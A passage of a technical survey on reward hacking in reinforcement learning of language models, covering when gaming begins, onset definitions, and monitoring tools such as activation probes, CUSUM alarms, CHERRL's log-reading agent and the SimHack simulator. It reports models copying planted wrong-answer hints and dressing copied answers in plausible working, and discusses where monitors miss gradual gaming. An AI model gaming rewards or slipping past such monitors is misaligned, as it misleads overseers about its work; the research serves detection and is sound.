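An experiment with a half-billion-parameter model shows that an accurate probe can add little. The model solved arithmetic problems, and a planted bug made the checker accept one particular wrong answer as well as the right one. At first the model never produced this wrong answer, so training could not reinforce it. The experimenter then made the problems harder and put the wrong answer in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the hint every time.

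A linear classifier on the model's activations ranked a copied answer above an honest one 99.8% of the time. But a program that compared the answer with the hint was right 100% of the time, and using only the size of the answer gave 98%. Before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful, classifying from the activations gave 56.5%, close to chance.

The experimenter next tried to produce a better-hidden exploit by requiring the model to show its working. Copying alone then earned nothing, so to exploit the reward the model would have had to invent steps that led to the wrong answer. Instead, it learned to solve the problems honestly, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%.

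The experiment used a toy task and one run per condition, so it cannot show that hidden exploits never emerge. They did emerge in GRIFT's mathematics test, where models surrounded a copied answer with plausible working. Swapping the hint still exposed them, but only because the experimenters knew where it was. Internal methods are therefore most useful when nobody knows what the exploit looks like or when no exact check exists, as is the case for most graded rewards, such as marks for essays.

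### Do these methods transfer to graded rewards?

Most of the evidence comes from settings where an exploit either succeeds or fails.

| Study | Reward or training data | What counted as gaming |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Fraction of tests passed | One of three coding exploits |
| GRIFT | Right or wrong answer | Using a leaked answer, or guessing with unsound reasoning |
| EleutherAI | Fine-tuning on exploits, then a pass-or-fail check | A known type of coding exploit |
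| Wilhelm and colleagues | Fine-tuning on mixed examples | A yes-or-no verdict from GPT-4o |
| Arithmetic experiment | Accepted or rejected answer | Copying the hint |

PRIME is the only one of these studies that trained the model on a graded reward, and even there the exploits were discrete. But some programs in its runs came closer to gradual gaming. They passed the proxy tests but scored between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete tests, and they became more common partway through training, before outright hacks took over. The diagnostic set for $\Phi$ excludes them, so the PRIME score does not show whether the model represented them as partial failures.

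Some evidence from graded reward models suggests that a policy's activations carry relevant information. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* that responses with similar activations in the policy's deep layers tended to receive similar reward scores. Responses with the same human preference label also had more similar activations than responses with different labels. But to detect gaming, a monitor must find where reward and human preference diverge, and activations that correlate with both may not reveal this. Huang and colleagues used the activations to improve the reward model during training and did not test them as an early warning of gaming.

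*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses a measure closer to what monitoring requires. It defines energy as the sum of the absolute values of a layer's activations and measures how much the policy's final layer loses. In three model families, this loss increased more for responses that gamed a reward model than for normal responses from the same trained policies. The survey by Wang and colleagues recommends the measure for continuous monitoring because it needs no additional network.

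Normal responses from the trained policies also generally lost more energy than responses from before reinforcement learning. A rise in average energy loss could therefore reflect ordinary learning, as with the reward statistics. The survey interprets energy loss as a sign that the policy is ignoring the prompt and falling back on a template. This measure might miss an essay that answers the question in a slightly too confident tone, because such an essay doesn't ignore the prompt.

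#### Replacing the exploit label

Without a separate exploit to label, a developer would need a measure of how much each response is overrated. One option is to have a panel re-mark a few hundred responses and fit a linear function of the policy's activations $h$ to the gap between the proxy's mark and the panel's,

$$\hat u = w^{\top}h + c.$$

The developer could then average $\hat u$ over every rollout using little compute. The same approach would work for gradient fingerprints, but K-means would not, because it would split a continuous range of overrated responses at an arbitrary point.

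Averaging over thousands of rollouts removes most of the random error in these predictions but doesn't correct a function that has become outdated. If long answers were the most overrated when the panel marked them, $\hat u$ may mainly measure length. In that case, the average wouldn't change if the policy later became more confident without writing more. The panel would have to keep marking new responses, although less often than if it were the only monitor.

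For PRIME's direct probes, the developer could replace the hacked programs with pairs of essays that the panel considers equally good, one more confident than the other. At each checkpoint, the developer would ask the policy which essay the judge will prefer and whether that essay is really better. But a language model may well be able to predict before training that judges like confident prose. In the coding runs, $\Phi$ started near 0.15 and had room to rise. With essays, it could start so high that it has little room to rise, and the developer would get no warning.

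Importance sampling would help least, because it is useful when an exploit is too rare to observe, and slightly overconfident essays are common from the start. If a fifth of essays are overrated by at least a tenth of a mark, 400 ordinary samples are enough to estimate that share with a standard error of two percentage points.

A policy may also come to game the judge gradually without learning anything about it. Under the covariance rule from the idealised model of training, confident essays become more common whenever they score higher, whether or not the policy represents the reason. EleutherAI's early exploits mostly arose from ordinary reasoning, which shows that a model can exploit a checker without apparently planning to. If a policy's tone drifts in this way, its activations may change only as fast as its essays do, in which case monitoring the activations would not detect the drift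 any earlier than reading the essays.

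## Does gaming of graded rewards begin gradually or suddenly?

If gaming grows slowly, a developer can check a run against a fixed baseline every hundred steps, but if a policy can learn an exploit within twenty steps, the developer has to check much more often. The published evidence seems to support both gradual and sudden onset. Experiments with reward models found smooth curves, while experiments with simulated traffic and epidemics found abrupt drops.

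### Smooth curves from reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the gaming of reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses labelled by the large model. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded the large model's score as the gold reward.

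They optimised in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy itself. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the gold score of that policy to zero. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

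where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger $\beta$ means that the gold score turns down sooner. In both methods, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy reward model grew.

For example, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ in the second formula. Proxy scores eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$, so suppose the proxy score gains one point per unit of $d$.

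| $d$ | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 1.68 | 1.32 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 | 2.71 |
| 6 | 36 | 6.0 | 1.70 | 4.30 |
| 8 | 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 | 6.65 |

The gold score peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, at about $d = 4.5$, and changes gradually on either side. It stays within about 0.01 of its peak between KL divergences of 16 and 25 ($d = 4$ to $d = 5$). In the runs, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew at a roughly steady rate and a plot against steps would look much the same. A developer who declares onset when the gap reaches 0.5 would place it at $d = 1.9$, less than half as far into the run as a developer who waits for the gold score to fall.

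Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. But the reinforcement-learning formula fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. It therefore describes the later stages of gaming much better than the first ones, which matter most for early detection.

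### Sharp drops in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found a different pattern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments, in which the agents controlled self-driving cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during an epidemic, played the video game Riverraid, or gave insulin to a patient with diabetes. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the road network.

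For each of nine proxy rewards, Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Larger agents earned a lower true reward under five of the proxies, and in four of these cases the drop was sudden. The researchers call such a sudden drop a phase transition.

One of the four cases involved cars joining a highway. The true reward penalised long journeys, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged the self-driving car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, so the cars on the highway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car never finished its journey.

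A graded proxy can produce a jump like this when two strategies compete. Suppose that merging earns a proxy reward of $5 + c$ and blocking the ramp earns $2 + 2c$, where $c$ is the agent's skill. An agent that maximizes the proxy merges while $c$ is below 3 and blocks the ramp when $c$ is above 3. Its true reward drops abruptly at that point, although the value of each strategy changes smoothly. The proxy reward does not jump, because both strategies earn 8 when $c = 3$. Pan and colleagues report that the proxy also rose rapidly at their thresholds, which suggests that the smaller networks could not find or carry out the exploit at all.

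In the insulin case, larger agents gave more insulin. This lowered the patient's health risk but raised the cost of treatment, and the true reward fell without a phase transition.

#### How both results can hold

Each curve by Gao and colleagues follows one policy through stages of optimisation, while each point on the main curves by Pan and colleagues is a different agent after training. If a small network merges into traffic and a larger one blocks the ramp, the comparison doesn't show whether the larger one learned to block over ten training steps or ten thousand.

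Each study also briefly tested the other's variable. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Two sizes are too few to rule out a threshold, and they warn that phase changes could break their trends once policies can deliberately manipulate a reward model. Pan and colleagues varied training time only in Riverraid, using a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell as the proxy kept rising. Varying network size had produced no misalignment with this proxy, so a developer can't assume that capability and training time have the same effect.

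#### Detecting aberrant agents

Extrapolating a trend doesn't predict a sudden drop, so Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy that people have checked and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic. Their baseline detectors run the unknown policy and compare its action probabilities with those of the trusted policy in the same situations. They use one of two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions, Jensen–Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance, and take its mean or range over an episode. The table shows how often each detector ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one, where chance is 50%.

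| Task and flaw in the proxy | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, limited area | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, wrong quantity | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| Epidemic, wrong quantity | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

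Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. The better figures rest on few comparisons. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones make only 21 pairs, so 81% means 17 correct rankings. The detectors' best F1 score on that task was 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies. Like KL divergence, these distances can't distinguish gaming from improvement.

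### CHERRL

CHERRL, the testbed that Wang, Hao and colleagues built, is better suited to the question because it follows gaming step by step within a run. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, either on instruction-following tasks from a data set called VerInstruct or on medical questions from HealthBench. One judge gave each response a rubric score between 0 and 1, which served as the clean reward. A second judge looked for one chosen feature. The proxy reward was

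$$r_{\text{proxy}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge detects the feature and 0 if not. The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, self-praise and a rigid format such as a three-part structure. Of the eight combinations of feature and data set, six led to gaming. A warm tone on VerInstruct and the rigid format on HealthBench did not, probably because the model so rarely produced them there.

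Rubric scores in CHERRL can change by small amounts, but the unearned bonus is always 0 or 0.5. The reward gap is therefore half the share of outputs that receive the bonus, so a gap of 0.08 means that 16% of outputs receive it. CHERRL shows how discrete triggers spread when the rest of the reward is graded, but not what happens when a judge gives slightly higher scores to slightly more confident answers.

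#### Twelve definitions of onset

Wang and colleagues declare onset when both the reward gap and shortcut prevalence, the share of high-scoring outputs that contain the feature, are high enough. They use three thresholds for the reward gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for shortcut prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). For each of the twelve pairs of thresholds, they find the first step at which both signals, averaged over five steps, reach their thresholds. They take the most common of these twelve steps as the onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of an interval around it.

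Prevalence, the share of high-scoring outputs that use the shortcut, tends to exceed the share of all outputs that use it. An output is high-scoring if its proxy reward is at least 0.99, and the shortcut adds a bonus of 0.5, so an output that uses it needs a clean score of only 0.49. Suppose 10% of outputs use the shortcut, 60% of all outputs have a clean score of at least 0.49, and 20% have a clean score of at least 0.99. If use of the shortcut is unrelated to the clean score, 25% of high-scoring outputs use it.

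| Data set and feature | Declared onset (step) | Interval | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In four of the six runs, all twelve definitions agree to within 14 steps, but in the VerInstruct format run they differ by as much as 142 steps. Much of this is explained by how fast the gaming spread. Prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps in the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, while in the format run it took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. In log-odds, which rise at a constant rate in the idealised model of a trigger, prevalence rose about 26 times as fast in the HealthBench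 run.

Both runs had the same all-or-nothing bonus of 0.5, so a discrete trigger does not guarantee a sudden onset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the format spread slowly because it was harder to write. When they asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the other features in 95% to 100%.

#### The size of the bonus

Gaming began earlier when the bonus was larger. In the HealthBench run that rewarded particular words, the declared onset was step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The size of the bonus had less effect on how fast gaming then spread, with the rise from 20% to 60% taking 29, 18 and 20 steps respectively. GRPO may be the reason, because it divides by the standard deviation, which can cancel the size of a bonus.

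In the format run, prevalence reached 30% at step 311 or 312 with all three bonuses, but the declared onset was step 316 with the smallest bonus and step 262 with the largest. This would happen if the gap thresholds stayed the same, because a gap of 0.08 requires 27% of outputs to earn a bonus of 0.3 but only 8% to earn a bonus of 1.0. The earlier onset would then result from defining onset by a gap in reward units, not from faster gaming.

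#### Shortcuts that accompany success

The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the shortcut in a successful output (one with a clean score above 0.5) divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one. If 20% of successful outputs and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the ratio is 0.25/0.43, or 0.58. A ratio below 1 means that training on the clean reward discourages the shortcut, so the bonus has to outweigh that effect before the shortcut can spread.

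The order of the six onsets broadly supports this explanation, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between odds ratio and onset. However, there were only six runs, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues claim that the relationship also holds when the bonus changes, but this is inconsistent with their own figures. On HealthBench with a bonus of 0.3, the format had a higher odds ratio than the favoured words (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (316 against 133). The same happened with a bonus of 1.0.

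#### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues also built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that can search the training logs and run its own calculations on them. It receives the prompts, rubrics, outputs and proxy scores, but not the clean score or the bonus. In successful searches, it compares early outputs with late ones and forms a hypothesis about the shortcut. It then counts how often the suspected feature appears at steps in between, and searches more finely around the steps where the feature becomes more frequent.

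The best version's estimates differed from the declared onsets by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The format run accounted for 82 of these, though the estimate for that run, step 383, still fell within the interval. A general coding agent using the same language model had a total error of 198 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged three outputs at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, missed three of the six runs. Giving one of them the proxy scores did not help.

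A detector has to compare outputs from different training steps because an answer that ends by inviting further questions looks harmless on its own. It also has to check steps from the middle of the run. An earlier version of the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words, and dated the onset of gaming to step 631 instead of step 116. The comparison with the simpler monitors isn't entirely fair, though, because the agent processed about 17 times as much text. All six test runs contained gaming, so the tests couldn't measure a false-alarm rate.

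### Definitions of onset in other studies

Other researchers define onset at a much higher rate of gaming. In the PRIME experiments, Beigi and colleagues required a sustained hack rate of 25%, and Deng and colleagues wait until half of all rollouts are hacks. The choice of definition matters much more in a slow run than in a fast one. The table shows how long after gaming reached 16% of outputs each definition would be met, based on the speeds of the two CHERRL runs compared above and assuming that the log-odds keep rising at the same rate.

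| Share of outputs required | Delay at the speed of the HealthBench words run | Delay at the speed of the format run |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (lowest gap threshold in CHERRL) | 0 steps | 0 steps |
| 25% (PRIME) | about 6 steps | about 150 steps |
| 50% (Deng and colleagues) | about 17 steps | about 430 steps |

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) instead counts a coding model as hacking once exploiting responses outnumber correct ones. Under this rule, two models that take up an exploit at the same rate can have different onsets, because onset also depends on how good each model is at the task. Exploiting responses must exceed about 9% of all responses if 10% of the other responses are correct, and about 44% if 80% are correct.

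Researchers must also decide what counts as a hack. Deng and colleagues include programs that solve the task correctly but also define a sham test that would accept a wrong answer. This definition is reasonable if the aim is to catch intent, but it means that hacking can begin before true performance suffers. The presence of a shortcut can also be a matter of degree. In CHERRL, five authors rated the shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant in 120 responses, without knowing which training step each response came from. All five agreed on 71% of the responses, and nearly all the disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

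### One drift, three measures

The same slow change can look gradual, fast or instantaneous depending on how a researcher measures it. Suppose a judge scores essays from 0 to 1 and gives confident ones an unearned bonus. The bonus varies between essays with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its mean rises by 0.0005 at every step. The researcher counts an essay as overrated if its bonus exceeds 0.15, and defines onset as the step when half of the essays are overrated.

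| Step | Mean bonus | Essays overrated | Onset declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.1% | no |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2% | no |
| 200 | 0.10 | 16% | no |
| 300 | 0.15 | 50% | yes |
| 400 | 0.20 | 84% | yes |
| 500 | 0.25 | 98% | yes |
| 600 | 0.30 | 99.9% | yes |

On a graph, the mean bonus is a straight line, while the share of overrated essays is an S-curve that is nearly flat for the first 100 steps and steep between steps 200 and 400. The declared onset is a vertical jump at step 300, even though the policy changed no differently at that step than at step 299.

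The steepness of the S-curve depends on how much the essays vary. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the share takes about 256 steps to climb from 10% to 90%. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same climb would take 51 steps, even though the mean would rise no faster. A hack rate can therefore seem to jump just because the policy's outputs have become more alike.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes this effect in tests of ability, where the share of successes can rise abruptly as a smooth underlying score passes through a threshold. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this explains the sudden gains that some larger language models show. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a later analysis of thousands of models found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But *Understanding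 Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong accuracy with two continuous measures, and the tipping point remained. A threshold can therefore create an apparent jump, but some jumps remain under continuous measures. Chauhan's claim that reward hacking is a phase transition rests on a hacking rate, so it has yet to pass this check.

Averages can also make sudden changes look gradual. If a policy suddenly adopts an exploit on each of 400 prompts, one prompt per step, the average over all prompts rises in a straight line for 400 steps. The smooth curves that Gao and colleagues found are also averages, and they note that results for single questions are less regular. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 sampling selected "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about a tornado,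 with a gold score of −0.34, and best-of-30,000 selected a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The proxy score never fell as the number of samples increased. Best-of-$n$ sampling replaces one whole answer with another, so these jumps don't show that a policy in training would also jump, but a smooth average doesn't rule it out.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The best evidence for gradual gaming under a graded reward comes from runs with ordinary reward models and rubric judges. In some of these runs, Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same small errors become more frequent. The clearest evidence on timing comes from CHERRL, where the bonus is all or nothing. These experiments differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of using a graded bonus instead of an all-or-nothing one.

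A direct test would keep the task, model and gameable trait the same and change only how the bonus depends on the trait. Let $x$ be the share of an answer's sentences that contain an emphatic word such as "certainly". One group of runs would receive a continuous bonus of $0.5x$. A second would receive a stepwise bonus of 0.5 if $x$ exceeds a cut-off, and nothing otherwise. A third would receive no bonus, to show how $x$ changes during training when the trait isn't rewarded.

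To be equal in size, the two bonuses need the same variance in the starting policy as well as the same maximum, because under the covariance rule a bonus unrelated to quality initially grows at a rate equal to its variance. If $x$ has a standard deviation of 0.05 in the starting policy, the continuous bonus has a standard deviation of 0.025. The stepwise bonus matches this if 0.25% of the starting outputs pass the cut-off. With a much higher cut-off, the policy might never produce an output that earns the bonus, and the experiment would then test the effect of the bonus's rarity instead of its shape.

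The researchers would then record the full distribution of $x$ in each group, both for each prompt and on average. If the shape of the bonus determines the onset, $x$ should climb steadily under the continuous bonus. Under the stepwise bonus, it should stay low, then rise quickly and stop just above the cut-off, because further emphasis adds no reward. If $x$ climbs at a similar pace in both groups, the speed probably depends more on how easily the policy can produce the trait than on the shape of the bonus, as the CHERRL format run suggests. Repeating the test with a trait harder to write would help separate these explanations.

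Each group would need several runs, all with the same prompt order and number of rollouts per prompt, because starting with easy prompts or sampling more rollouts could make gaming start earlier in the experiments by Deng and colleagues. Other groups could give the bonus in 5 or 20 equal steps, to show how finely graded a reward has to be before gaming stops looking like the spread of a trigger.

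## How much warning the methods give

How much warning a monitor gives depends on how quickly gaming increases. A slow rise takes longer to detect than a sudden one, but it also leaves more time before the gaming becomes serious.

### Jumps and ramps

A monitor reads a noisy signal, such as the gap between a judge's marks and a panel's, and has to decide when a rise is too large to be chance. One standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control and adds up small deviations over many steps. Let $x_t$ be the signal at step $t$, measured in standard deviations above its normal level. CUSUM keeps a running total

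$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$. Subtracting $k$ at every step keeps ordinary fluctuations from adding up. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm.

Take $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, and ignore the noise for now. If the signal jumps by 1, each step adds 0.5 to the total, and the alarm comes after 10 steps. If the signal instead climbs by 0.01 per step, the total stays at zero until step 50, when the signal passes $k$. It then grows by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, and reaches 5 at step 82. In general, a jump of size $\delta$ takes $h/(\delta - k)$ steps to detect, and a ramp with slope $c$ takes about

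$$\frac{k}{c} + \sqrt{\frac{2h}{c}}.$$

A ramp half as steep, at 0.005 per step, takes about 145 steps.

A slower ramp can take longer to detect and still give more warning. Suppose the developer declares onset when the signal is 2 standard deviations above normal. The ramp of 0.01 per step reaches that level at step 200, so an alarm at step 82 has a lead time of 118 steps. The slower ramp reaches it at step 400, and its alarm has a lead time of about 255 steps. A jump of 2 standard deviations reaches it immediately, and the alarm comes a few steps later, so the lead time is negative. To warn of a jump, a monitor has to track another signal that changes earlier, which is why some researchers look inside the model.

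### Delay and false alarms

Noise sometimes sets off the alarm when nothing has changed. A higher threshold makes these false alarms rarer but delays every alarm. The table assumes $k = 0.5$. Its false-alarm figures also assume that the noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step.

| Threshold $h$ | Average steps between false alarms | Steps to detect a jump of 1 | Steps to detect a ramp of 0.01 per step |
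|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 78 |
| 5 | 930 | 10 | 82 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 | 90 |

In a clean run of 400 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 35% with a threshold of 5 and 2% with a threshold of 8. The higher threshold lengthens the detection delay by more than half for the jump but by only a tenth for the ramp, because most of the ramp's delay is the wait until it passes $k$.

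A developer who expects slow gaming should therefore lower $k$. With $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8.5$, false alarms are about as rare as with the original settings, and the alarm for the ramp comes at step 66 instead of 82. However, detecting the jump takes 12 steps instead of 10.

Larger batches help because they reduce the noise, so the same drift is steeper relative to the standard deviation. If the signal is an average over rollouts, four times as many rollouts halve its standard deviation. The ramp then climbs by 0.02 standard deviations per step, and the original alarm comes at step 47. With sixteen times as many rollouts, it comes at step 28. The gain is smaller if the extra rollouts come from the same prompts, because part of the noise comes from differences in prompt difficulty between batches.

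CUSUM is no better than other statistics at separating gaming from honest improvement. Applied to the mean proxy reward, it would raise an alarm in any run where the model was learning, so it needs a signal that stays level in an honest run. The calibrated reward gap is a reasonable choice. Suppose a panel re-marks 300 responses every 25 steps, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across responses, and gaming widens its mean by 0.0005 per step. The mean gap then rises by about 1.1 standard errors between checks, and the alarm comes at the third or fourth check, which is step 75 or 100. The gap itself would reach 0.08 at step 160.

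Every alarm of this kind also needs a baseline, which takes time to collect. The variance detector in rlwatch has a 50-step warm-up because reward variance is noisy early in training, so it can't raise an alarm before step 50. In the CHERRL run that rewarded a warm tone in medical answers, hacking began at step 68, so the detector could have given at most 18 steps of warning.

### Reported lead times

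The table shows how much warning four methods gave in their own studies.

| Method | Reward | Definition of onset | Lead | Lead as a share of time to onset | False alarms | Runs or cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME score, Beigi and colleagues | Graded, with discrete exploits | 25% of rollouts are hacks at two checks in a row | 40 steps | 24% | No rate in the main results | Average over runs of one model |
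| Autocorrelation of the hacking rate, Chauhan | Binary, graded or mixed | Start of hacking, no threshold given | 700 to 2,800 steps | 33% to 56% | None in 12 cases without hacking | 20 combinations of supervision and difficulty |
| Evaluator Stress Test, Akter and colleagues | Graded | Human raters prefer the model's responses less than half the time | 3 checkpoints out of 10 | About 43% to 50% | 6.2% of responses | 32 combinations of task, model size, training method and judge |
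| GRIFT, Wang and colleagues | Binary | None; hacks exceed 90% near step 20 | None reported; 15 steps from the first check | 75% | Not separated from misses | One mathematics task |

The PRIME figure is the gap between step 124, when the score crossed 0.35, and step 164, when sustained hacking began. The Evaluator Stress Test share assumes that the alarms Akter and colleagues report for summarisation, at checkpoints 3 and 4, are typical. The GRIFT figures give only the time from a point when the method could already recognise hacks to the point when hacks took over.

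At least a fifth of responses were already hacks at GRIFT's first check. Under the PRIME study's definition of onset, GRIFT might therefore have given no warning, even though its share of 75% looks like the best result.

The PRIME lead also depends on the definition of onset. If the log-odds of hacking had kept rising at the same rate as between steps 164 and 180, half of all rollouts would have been hacks by about step 190. Defining onset as that 50% hack rate would give the same alarm a lead of about 65 steps, while defining it as a 5% hack rate would give no lead.

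Warning times measured in steps are not directly comparable between studies either. GRIFT's mathematics run was almost entirely hacked after 20 steps, while Chauhan's series covers 10,000. Dividing the warning time by the time to onset corrects for the length of the run, but not for differences in the definition of onset or the choice of threshold.

Chauhan measures false alarms by counting warnings in cases without hacking, whereas Akter and colleagues count individual honest responses that were flagged. At their rate, a check of 300 honest responses would flag about 19, so a developer would still need a rule for how many flagged responses amount to a warning, and the number of false warnings per run depends on that rule.

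Lead times can also shrink later in training. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already hacking, blocked two of its three exploits and continued training. The model began using the remaining exploit more only 12 to 17 steps after its score for reasoning about that exploit rose. A developer who fixes one loophole should expect less warning before the model turns to another.

A fair comparison would run every method on the same training runs, including some without reward hacking, using one definition of onset and thresholds fixed in advance. It should also report how often each method must sample and label responses, since a 40-step warning is of little use if the developer can run the method only every 50 steps.

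### Forecasting an onset and locating it afterwards

A forecast can use only data from before the alarm, but a method that dates onset after the run can use the whole log. Wang and colleagues' detection agent for CHERRL dates onset after the run, and its estimates missed the declared onsets by a total of 120 steps over six runs. Two estimates were slightly early, but they were not warnings. In the medical run that rewarded self-praise, for example, the agent chose step 454, six steps before the declared onset, but it had access to later outputs in which self-praise was common.

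To test such an agent as a forecaster, researchers could give it the log up to step 50, then up to step 60, and so on, and record when it first raises an alarm. This would probably be much harder than working from the full log, because the agent compares early outputs with late ones, and few outputs before onset use the shortcut.

Estimating when reward hacking began is still useful afterwards, because a developer can then choose which saved checkpoint to return to and which later outputs to remove from any further training data. If the estimate is 20 steps early, the developer loses 20 steps of good training, but if it is 20 steps late, the restored policy has already started gaming the reward. In the slow format run, the agent's estimate was 82 steps late.

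### SimHack

SimHack, the simulator by Deng and colleagues, takes a training recipe and predicts, before training begins, when hacks will make up half of all rollouts. A recipe consists of the starting policy, the prompts and their order, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per prompt. The data cover 33 recipes and more than 19 million rollouts on programming problems. The reward is nearly binary, with 3 points for passing the check and 0.5 for code that compiles.

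The simulator doesn't model the network's parameters. It stores each prompt's probabilities of a correct answer, a hack or something else as log-odds relative to "something else", plus an offset $\Delta$ that starts at zero and represents everything training has changed. A simulated training step goes as follows:

1. Select the prompts that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw random outcomes for each prompt from its current probabilities.
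3. Give each outcome an advantage by comparing its reward with the others for the same prompt, as GRPO does.
4. Update the offsets of all prompts, including those not in the batch.

Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\,\Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate. $A_t$ strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, and $b_t$ adds new ones. Both depend on the outcomes drawn in this step.

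Suppose a prompt starts with 30% correct answers, 1% hacks and 69% other failures. If the offset for hacking rises to 1 and the offset for correct answers stays at zero, the share of hacks rises to 2.7%. At an offset of 4 it is 36%, and at 5 it is 60%. The share follows the same S-curve as with a discrete trigger, but the simulator learns from data how fast a policy moves along it.

Hacks on one problem can make hacks on others more likely. With 992 prompts and two behaviours, a full table of these influences would have almost 4 million entries for each of $A$ and $b$. SimHack instead gives each prompt two short lists of numbers, one for how strongly it influences other prompts and one for how strongly they influence it. Deng and colleagues choose the numbers that make the outcomes in the reference runs most likely. They then run the simulation 100 times for each new recipe, which gives a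 distribution of onset steps rather than a single estimate.

The fitted numbers also show which prompts spread hacking most. On the highest-ranked prompt, the model's program returned memorised answers for three inputs and zero for almost every other input. Such hard-coding was at first rarer than ordinary mistakes that happened to pass the visible examples, but it eventually became the dominant behaviour.

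#### How accurate the predictions are

SimHack's 11.3% error in predicting the median onset is an average over eight recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model, with ten actual runs per recipe. The ten reference runs of the smaller model all used the same recipe. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85, compared with 0.67 when five actual runs of each recipe were used as the prediction. With only eight recipes, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

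One of the eight recipes, which used a lower learning rate, makes the average error look slightly better than it should. Its error is exactly zero for both SimHack and the actual runs, probably because none of the real or simulated runs reached onset. Deng and colleagues assign the final step to any run that never does. Without this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five actual runs.

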